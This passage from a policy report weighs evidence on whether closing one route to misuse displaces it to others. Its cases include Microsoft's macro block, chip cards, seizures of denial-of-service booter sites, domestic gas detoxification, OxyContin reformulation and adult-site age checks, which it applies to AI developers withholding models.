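Even a complete count of attacks would not be enough to measure displacement. Suppose hackers make 200 attacks a month, 100 with a hosted model and 100 with open ones. The hosted model's provider then introduces a restriction that ends 40 of the attacks made with that model.

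| | Attacks with the hosted model | Attacks with open models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The 40 attacks move to open models | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| The 40 attacks stop | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| The 40 attacks stop, and newcomers make 40 with open models | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The second and fourth rows have identical numbers, but the restriction prevented no attacks in the second and 40 in the fourth. In the fourth, the newcomers would have come even without the restriction, and the total would have reached 240.

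To tell these cases apart, investigators would have to follow the same people from one model to another. AI companies could do this in part by sharing identifying details of the accounts they ban, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. Companies that host open-weight models could do the same. This would still miss people who run models on their own computers. Investigators of break-ins could fill some of that gap by recording which model the attacker used whenever the evidence shows it.

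Researchers would also need a consistent measure of all attacks, with or without AI. They could use a fixed set of decoy servers to record every attempted break-in, which would not depend on victims reporting incidents. Finally, researchers would need to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. A restriction that applied in one country but not in its neighbours would help, as Italy's block on ChatGPT did for the study of software developers, although hackers can disguise their location.

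## What attackers did when a common route was closed

AI companies can rarely track someone who misuses one model and then moves to another. Researchers who study ordinary cybercrime and fraud have better evidence, because companies and police have sometimes closed a common route on a known date while someone was counting attacks.

An attacker who loses a route can change method or keep the same method and change provider. A burglar who can't pick a new lock can break a window, and a customer who loses one website selling an illegal service can buy the same service from another. Someone who loses access to an AI capability can often change provider, which usually takes less effort than learning a new method.

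### Malicious Office documents

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. For years, criminals emailed Word and Excel files containing malicious macros and persuaded recipients to click the button that ran them. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would disable an old kind of Excel macro by default. In February 2022, it announced that Office would also block VBA macros, the more common kind, in files from the internet.

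The security company Proofpoint counted the malicious email campaigns that its analysts examined before and after these announcements. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* gives these changes between October 2021 and June 2022:

| Attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | About −66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Nearly +175% |
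| ISO disk images, a type of container | More than +150% |
| Windows shortcuts | +1,675% |

Windows labels files that come from the internet, and Office uses that label to decide whether to block a macro. A downloaded container, which is a file that holds other files, got the label, but a document taken out of it did not. Some criminals therefore kept using macros by putting the documents in containers, though the recipient still had to agree to run the macros. Others sent containers holding shortcuts or programs that installed malicious software without a macro.

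These percentages do not show whether the new attachments fully replaced the old ones. Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, a drop of about 49, according to Computer Weekly. A 175% rise in campaigns using containers and shortcuts would make up for that drop only if criminals had already been running about 28 of them. If they had been running ten, the rise would replace about a third of the loss.

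Microsoft's block may not explain the whole change. According to The Record, Microsoft paused the VBA block in July 2022 after customers complained, then reinstated it. Most of the measured fall therefore came before Microsoft had finished enforcing the block. Criminals may have prepared for the block, since Microsoft had announced it in advance. A single gang can also shift the totals. Use of the old Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more email that month.

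Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email, so it benefits from publicity about new threats. But NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, also reported that criminals were switching to disk images, shortcuts and web-page attachments because of Microsoft's changes.

Some of the substitutes did not last. Several criminal groups sent malware in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in the first three months of 2023. IBM's security research team, X-Force, saw very little of this after March, probably because Microsoft began blocking dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents in April. Malicious disk images also became less common that year.

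By then, no single technique had replaced macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals trying one file type after another and copying whichever group seemed to be succeeding. The better-funded groups could afford to develop and test new methods. Microsoft had therefore made email attacks more work, at least for a while. However, Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than infected computers, so its figures cannot show how many people the block protected.

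### Chip payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes the card much harder to copy. But the chip does nothing when a customer types the card number into a website, so online fraud was an obvious alternative for criminals who had relied on counterfeit cards.

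British banks introduced chip cards with PINs from 2003, and shops began requiring the PIN in February 2006. The card industry's published loss figures, in millions of pounds, were roughly as follows:

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Online, telephone and mail-order fraud | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 341 |

Counterfeiting rose before it fell because the new cards still had magnetic stripes. Criminals copied the stripes and used the counterfeits in countries where shops and cash machines did not check the chip. Fraud abroad on British cards grew from about £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008, then declined as more countries adopted chips and banks got better at spotting suspicious payments.

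Online, telephone and mail-order fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Over the longer period from 2000 to 2008, it rose by 350%, but online shopping grew by more than 1,000%, from about £3.5 billion to £41 billion. Fraud therefore grew more slowly than the opportunities for it. This does not rule out displacement, because online fraud might have grown even more slowly without chip cards.

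In the United States, the main change came in October 2015, when card companies made shops that could not read chips liable for counterfeit fraud. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online retail sales grew by about 15% that year. At that rate, remote fraud would have reached about $3.9 billion. It was actually about $0.66 billion higher, close to the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud.

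This is what we would expect if most of the counterfeit fraud that disappeared had moved online. But this is only one year of data, and thefts of card numbers from online shops could also have raised remote fraud. We also do not know how much in-person fraud there would have been without chips. In Britain, total card fraud was about a third lower in 2011 than in 2004, but banks had also tightened their checks on online payments by then, so the fall was not due to chips alone.

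### Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Most customers have little technical skill. Some use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams.

Booters often bounce their traffic off other people's badly configured computers, which send the victim much larger messages than they receive. Researchers can run decoy computers that look badly configured in this way and count the attacks that try to use them.

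*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used such counts from June 2016 to April 2019. It estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the estimate. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to two later waves of police seizures, using two networks of decoys, a security company's records and the booters' own published totals.

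| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016: HackForums closes its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Apr 2018: police seize Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Dec 2018: FBI seizes 15 web addresses | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Dec 2022: police seize 49 web addresses | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more | No significant fall | None |

Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events in the news, so some matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on American and German targets fell significantly, but those on Russian targets did not. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge because the Dutch police had led the operation.

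*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about the seizures of December 2018. The study compared traffic records from two internet providers and a major exchange for the weeks before and after the seizures. Attackers sent far less traffic to the computers they bounce attacks off, but neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems attacked fell significantly.

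The two teams may both be right about what they measured. Kopp and colleagues counted attacked systems only for attacks that misuse time servers, whereas Collier and colleagues found that the fall was mostly in another type. Kopp and colleagues also did not adjust for the time of year. Collier and colleagues suggest that this hid part of the effect, because attacks usually rise over the holidays, which is why police chose December. But Vu and colleagues note that attacks often fall around Christmas, so they treat their own estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

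### Where the customers went

Before December 2018, three large booters and many small ones shared the market. The FBI's operation closed two of the large ones, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. Some smaller booters also gained customers, though sudden influxes of users could overwhelm them. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

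Some attackers probably changed method as well. From March 2019, the attack totals that booters published kept rising while the decoys recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues believe booters were moving to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic straight to the victim and so bypass the decoys. A researcher who relied only on decoys would have mistaken some of this change for a fall in attacks.

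The seizures of December 2022 took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 affected, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a slightly different web address. The revived sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Two major booters that escaped both waves of seizures kept growing at roughly their previous rate and did not take over the lost business after the first wave. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers may have found new booters or other ways to attack.

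The police redirected visitors from the seized booters' domains to a warning page, which let the researchers see when someone tried more than one. About a quarter of the IP addresses that reached the page came from more than one seized booter, so those visitors apparently knew of an alternative. The rest may have given up or gone straight to a booter that was still working, where the researchers could not see them.

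All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, and nine of them had already been seized in the first wave. This time their operators took a median of one hour to get a newly registered address working. The first wave may have driven out the less committed operators and left the best prepared. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that one booter, NightmareStresser, lost an address in 2022 and was still in business when the US Justice Department seized it again in September 2026.

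### Making booters harder to find or pay for

In 2016, HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. Attacks then stayed low for longer than after any of the police seizures in the table, even though the closure didn't shut down any booters and customers could still buy the same attacks if they knew where to look. The arrest of the alleged operators of vDOS, a leading booter, the month before may also have contributed.

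In 2015, PayPal began closing the accounts that booters used to collect payments. Researchers at New York University had identified the accounts by posing as customers of nearly two dozen booters. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, reported that some booters went out of business and more than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin, which greatly reduced their number of active customers.

The effect on vDOS is unusually clear because someone later leaked its database. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, used the database to study the service, which had launched 915,000 attacks in two years. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that by August 2015 vDOS's monthly income through PayPal had fallen by $12,458, or 44%, while its Bitcoin income had risen by $6,360. Bitcoin therefore made up for about half of the loss. But only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin,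 so much of the new income must have come from other people or from larger payments.

Attacks by vDOS fell by 40%, from just under 100,000 a month at the recorded peak to just under 60,000. The database covers only one booter, so it doesn't record how many former customers went to a rival. But PayPal was acting against many of vDOS's rivals at the same time, so customers who switched would often have faced the same payment problem.

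Britain's National Crime Agency tried to discourage people from using booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, instead of shutting them down. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept new users from starting.

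### Changing method and changing provider

The cases differ in how good the alternatives were, how much skill people needed to use them, and whether the restriction applied across the market:

| Restriction | Best substitute | People affected | Applied across the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office macro block | Other file types, none reliable for long | Criminals, from small gangs to well-funded groups | Yes, Microsoft controlled Office |
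| Chip cards | Online fraud, or stripe fraud abroad | Criminals who already had card data or could steal it | Within a country, once most shops had changed |
| Booter seizures | Another booter, nearly as good | Mostly unskilled customers | No, many booters survived |
| PayPal closures | Bitcoin, less convenient | Mostly unskilled customers | Partly, nearly two dozen booters |

Microsoft could change almost everyone's copy of Office, so criminals who attacked by email could not avoid the block by switching to a more permissive supplier. They had to change methods, and change again when Microsoft closed some of the alternatives. When police seized a booter, however, its customers could buy the same attack elsewhere. Even when police seized half the market at once, attacks recovered in about six weeks.

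Unskilled people can switch readily if the substitute is equally simple, but may give up over a small inconvenience if it is not. Booter customers are mostly unskilled, yet attacks recovered because another booter was just as easy to use and enough existing or new customers found one that worked. Most customers of the same kind did not take up Bitcoin, which was less familiar.

Withholding a capability at one AI developer probably has an effect like seizing a single booter if a similar hosted model is available elsewhere, and like the PayPal closures if the remaining substitutes are awkward to obtain. Companies that serve many providers, such as payment processors and app stores, may be able to make substitutes harder to obtain more widely, as payment companies did when they pressed Civitai to ban models of real people.

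The booter seizures could understate or overstate how much risk would move elsewhere if a developer withheld an AI model. Police seizures came with arrests and warnings, which may have frightened some customers away from every booter. Withholding a model carries no such threat, so more people may switch. But a booter operator can return the next day with the same software and a new address, while a rival developer that cannot yet build an equivalent model may need months.

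## Displacement measured in crime, medicine and age checks

To find out whether burglars have moved, criminologists count burglaries in three places. The treated area gets the new patrols, locks or lighting. The buffer is a ring of streets around it, where displaced burglars could most easily go. The control area is similar but far enough away that neither the patrols nor the displaced burglars should affect it, so its figures indicate what would have happened anyway. Suppose a city doubles its patrols in one district:

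| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected without the patrols | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| Buffer | 100 | 110 | 90 | +20 |
| Control | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

Burglary fell by 10% in the control area, so the city could have expected the same fall in the treated area and the buffer without the patrols. The patrols prevented 60 burglaries in the treated area, but the buffer had 20 more than expected. A third of those 60 burglaries therefore moved to the buffer, and the net reduction was 40. An analyst who compared the treated area only with its own past would have credited the patrols with preventing 80.

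The buffer reveals only burglars who move nearby, not those who travel across town, wait until the patrols end or switch to shoplifting.

### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion, the opposite effect, in 27%. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction in the treated area.

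The 26% is the share of checks whose results two reviewers recorded as "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the figures only as a general guide. Some checks may also have missed displacement because they covered the wrong place.

Crime prevented in one place may often not move elsewhere, because it depends on a convenient opportunity. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives the example of an industrial area that empties after closing time. If the owners put up fences and better locks, many offenders are likely to give up rather than look for another target.

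A large experiment in Bogotá had a less encouraging result. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Officers on the extra patrols visited each street six times a day for about 15 minutes, according to *Micro Places*, a summary by CEBCP, an American research centre on crime policy. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found modest reductions in crime on the treated streets, but in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. An earlier version of the paper ruled out a fall in total crime of more than 2% to 3%.

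Property crime seemed to move most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. The earlier version found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with a lasting motive are more likely to go elsewhere. A thief deterred from one street still needs money and may steal on another, whereas someone kept from a fight may calm down.

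Random assignment makes this study more reliable than most single evaluations, though its estimates of the direct effects were imprecise. It does not overturn the review, which covered many kinds of measure. Six short visits a day left a street without the extra police for more than 22 hours, whereas a measure such as a door lock works all day.

### Domestic gas and suicide in Britain

In the early 1960s, most British homes used gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers then switched to less poisonous gas and eventually to natural gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell.

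By the rough figures in Gizmodo's *Why have people stopped committing suicide with gas*, gas had accounted for about half of British suicides, and the total suicide rate had fallen by a third by the time the change was complete in the 1970s. Of every 100 suicides before the change, about 50 were by gas and 50 by other methods. Afterwards there were about 67, all by other methods. If nothing else had changed, the 17 additional deaths by other methods would mean that about a third of the gas deaths had been replaced. If gas had accounted for two-fifths of suicides instead of half, the replacement would be about a sixth.

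Some people probably did switch. Kreitman found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups. But unemployment was also rising. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found a strong correlation (0.88) between unemployment and suicides by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. Part of the increase might therefore have happened anyway, although Kreitman and Platt consider the link with unemployment complex and probably largely indirect.

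Other people may have switched methods and survived. An article in New Society (1973) noted that attempted suicides by self-poisoning had increased, and suggested that people were using methods that doctors could more often treat. If so, the harm per switcher, r in the earlier formula, was below 1. In Switzerland, total suicides also fell when domestic gas became less poisonous, and Lester concluded in *The Effect of the Detoxification of Domestic Gas in Switzerland* that people had not switched methods.

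A suicidal crisis is often brief, so someone who cannot act at once may get through it. The change also applied to the whole gas supply, so nobody could order the old gas from another company.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller designed to release its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the full dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and it stopped supplying the old one that August. Misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years, according to a national survey.

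The new pill replaced the old one everywhere in the United States, so no state could serve as a control. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common misuse had been before the change. Misuse ranged from 0.26% of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse of the old pill had been most common.

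Before 2010, heroin death rates were similar in states with high and low OxyContin misuse and followed similar trends. Afterwards, the rates diverged. For each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, a state had a 0.8-point larger fall in misuse and 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill eliminated.

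The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by 21% without the new pill, which would make the pill responsible for up to 80% of the increase. To get this figure, they had to extrapolate to a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

The researchers also tested other explanations. Florida had closed many clinics that supplied painkillers too freely, but the effect remained when they excluded Florida. Heroin had not become cheaper in the most affected states relative to the others. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once they accounted for OxyContin, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern.

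Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing and on access to heroin. They looked for the month when each trend changed, and found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Heroin deaths increased more in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before the reformulation.

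The two teams differ slightly on how far heroin offset the benefit. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. Alpert and colleagues also found no fall in total overdose deaths, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall.

Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so heroin deaths could have fully offset the prevented OxyContin deaths even if only a minority of users switched. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin, or about 23% of all respondents. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

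The study of overdoses ended three years after the change. The new pill might do more good over a longer period if it stops people from starting, because someone who never becomes addicted has no reason to look for heroin.

### Age checks on adult websites

Since January 2023, 25 American states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of these states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. People in the blocked states could switch to a rival site or keep visiting Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location.

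Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches in states that had passed an age-verification law with searches in weighted combinations of states that had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than expected. Searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher than expected, and searches for VPN services 23.6% higher.

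These percentages cannot be added together. If people had made 100 searches for the complying site and 50 for its rival, the first would have lost 51 searches and the second gained 24. Lang and colleagues explained in a 2025 version of the study that Google publishes relative search interest, not absolute counts. Google also assigns searches to places by internet address, so someone in Texas using a VPN may appear to be elsewhere. The researchers concluded that total use of adult sites had probably fallen.

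Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured the total more directly, using browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let a research company track them. The company knew where each owner lived, so a VPN did not hide the device's location. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open. The table breaks down the time people had spent on the 25 most-used adult sites before the restrictions.

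| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | About 50 |
| It stayed on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | About 30 |
| It moved to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | About 10 |
| It was no longer spent on adult sites | 0.49 | About 10 |

About 40 of the 50 hours on restricted sites continued in some form, so viewing that the laws could affect fell by only about a fifth. More people got around the block than changed provider. The researchers could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on Pornhub and other restricted sites. They also could not see private browsing, and their main results cover only the first two months.

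The records came only from adults, although the laws were meant to protect children. People aged 18 to 24 stopped less often than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might find ways around the laws too. But the fall was larger on computers in households with children than in other households. Brown and colleagues therefore consider the effect on children uncertain.

Britain later introduced nationwide age checks. Pornhub said its British visitors had fallen by 77%, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. The BBC could not verify the figure, and some of the missing visitors may have been using VPNs. In July 2026, the communications regulator Ofcom reported in *Report on the use of age assurance* that some sites without checks had become more popular. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks.

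An earlier decision by Pornhub is closer to withholding by a single developer. The site deleted every video from unverified uploaders, about 80% of its library, while its rivals kept theirs. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, found that Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 10% at mainstream rivals and by 55% at less regulated fringe sites.

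Mainstream rivals could have gained more visits than fringe sites despite growing by a smaller percentage. If they started with 100 million visits and fringe sites with 10 million, they would have gained 10 million and the fringe sites 5.5 million. Still, some people clearly moved to less careful providers. By contrast, Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25 after the age-verification laws. The results may differ because the laws left large rivals open with much the same content, while the deletion removed material that was easier to find on fringe sites.

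### Conditions that make displacement likely

These results differ partly because the cases differ in how strong and lasting people's motives are, whether they know of a close substitute, how easily they can switch to it, and how much of the supply the restriction covers.

People addicted to opioids had a lasting motive, unlike many people in a suicidal crisis. Heroin was a close substitute for OxyContin, and deaths rose most where heroin was easiest to find. Visitors to adult websites could switch in a minute or two without fear of punishment. The state age-check laws left half of viewing time untouched, whereas the change in Britain's gas reached every home that used gas.

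Displacement does not require all four, because even people with a weak motive can switch when switching is very easy. Few people need a particular adult website as badly as an addicted person needs opioids, yet about 80% of the affected viewing continued. Switching to heroin was much harder and more dangerous, but addiction drove some people to do it anyway.

The conditions also vary between AI misuses. Nobody has measured them directly, so the entries below are estimates based on the cases in earlier sections.

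| Misuse | Lasting motive? | Close, known substitute? | Cost of switching | Do other suppliers remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual making of fake sexual images | Often not | Yes, many websites | Low | Yes |
| Voice fraud | Yes, money | Yes, free cloning programs | Low for established fraudsters | Yes |
| Ordinary hacking | Usually | Yes, open-weight models and stolen access | Low to moderate | Yes |
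| Building attacks on new flaws | Yes | Often only after some months | Moderate to high | Few at first |
| Developing biological weapons | Yes, but in few people | Uncertain | Probably high | Uncertain |

Established voice fraudsters and ordinary hackers resemble Bogotá's thieves. They want money or access, and a refusal from one company does not change that, so displacement among them is likely to be high. It should be lower at first for attacks on new flaws, because the substitutes for a withheld model are worse or arrive later.

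It is harder to predict whether people who make fake sexual images would switch tools if one were restricted. Switching is easy, which suggests that most would find another way, as visitors to adult websites did, but the surge on Grok suggests that many would not. Habit may explain the difference, since visitors in the browsing study were already in the habit of using adult sites when theirs closed, while many of Grok's users were apparently new to such tools.

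### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most people in the age-verification studies were adults doing something legal, so their behaviour is a better guide to how legitimate users will respond to an AI model's refusals than to how criminals will. A programmer whose chatbot rejects a harmless request will probably switch to a competing one, which takes seconds.

AI substitutes also improve quickly. Open-weight models have been matching closed models' hacking ability after about four to seven months, whereas nearby streets in Bogotá did not become more attractive to thieves every few months. A study that measured displacement in the first eight weeks after a developer withheld a hacking model could therefore find very little, even if repeating it six months later would find a lot.

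Researchers have no obvious equivalent of the buffer area either, because they cannot count misuse that moves to private computers. They could at least use an unrelated kind of misuse as the control.

Finally, a few AI misusers may cause most of the harm. Suppose that 90 opportunists would each cause 1 unit of harm and 10 skilled criminals would each cause 50, for a total of 590. If all the opportunists give up and all the criminals find an equally good substitute, only 10% of the misusers switch, but total harm falls by only 90 units, or about 15%. To estimate what withholding achieves, researchers would need to know which people switched as well as how many.
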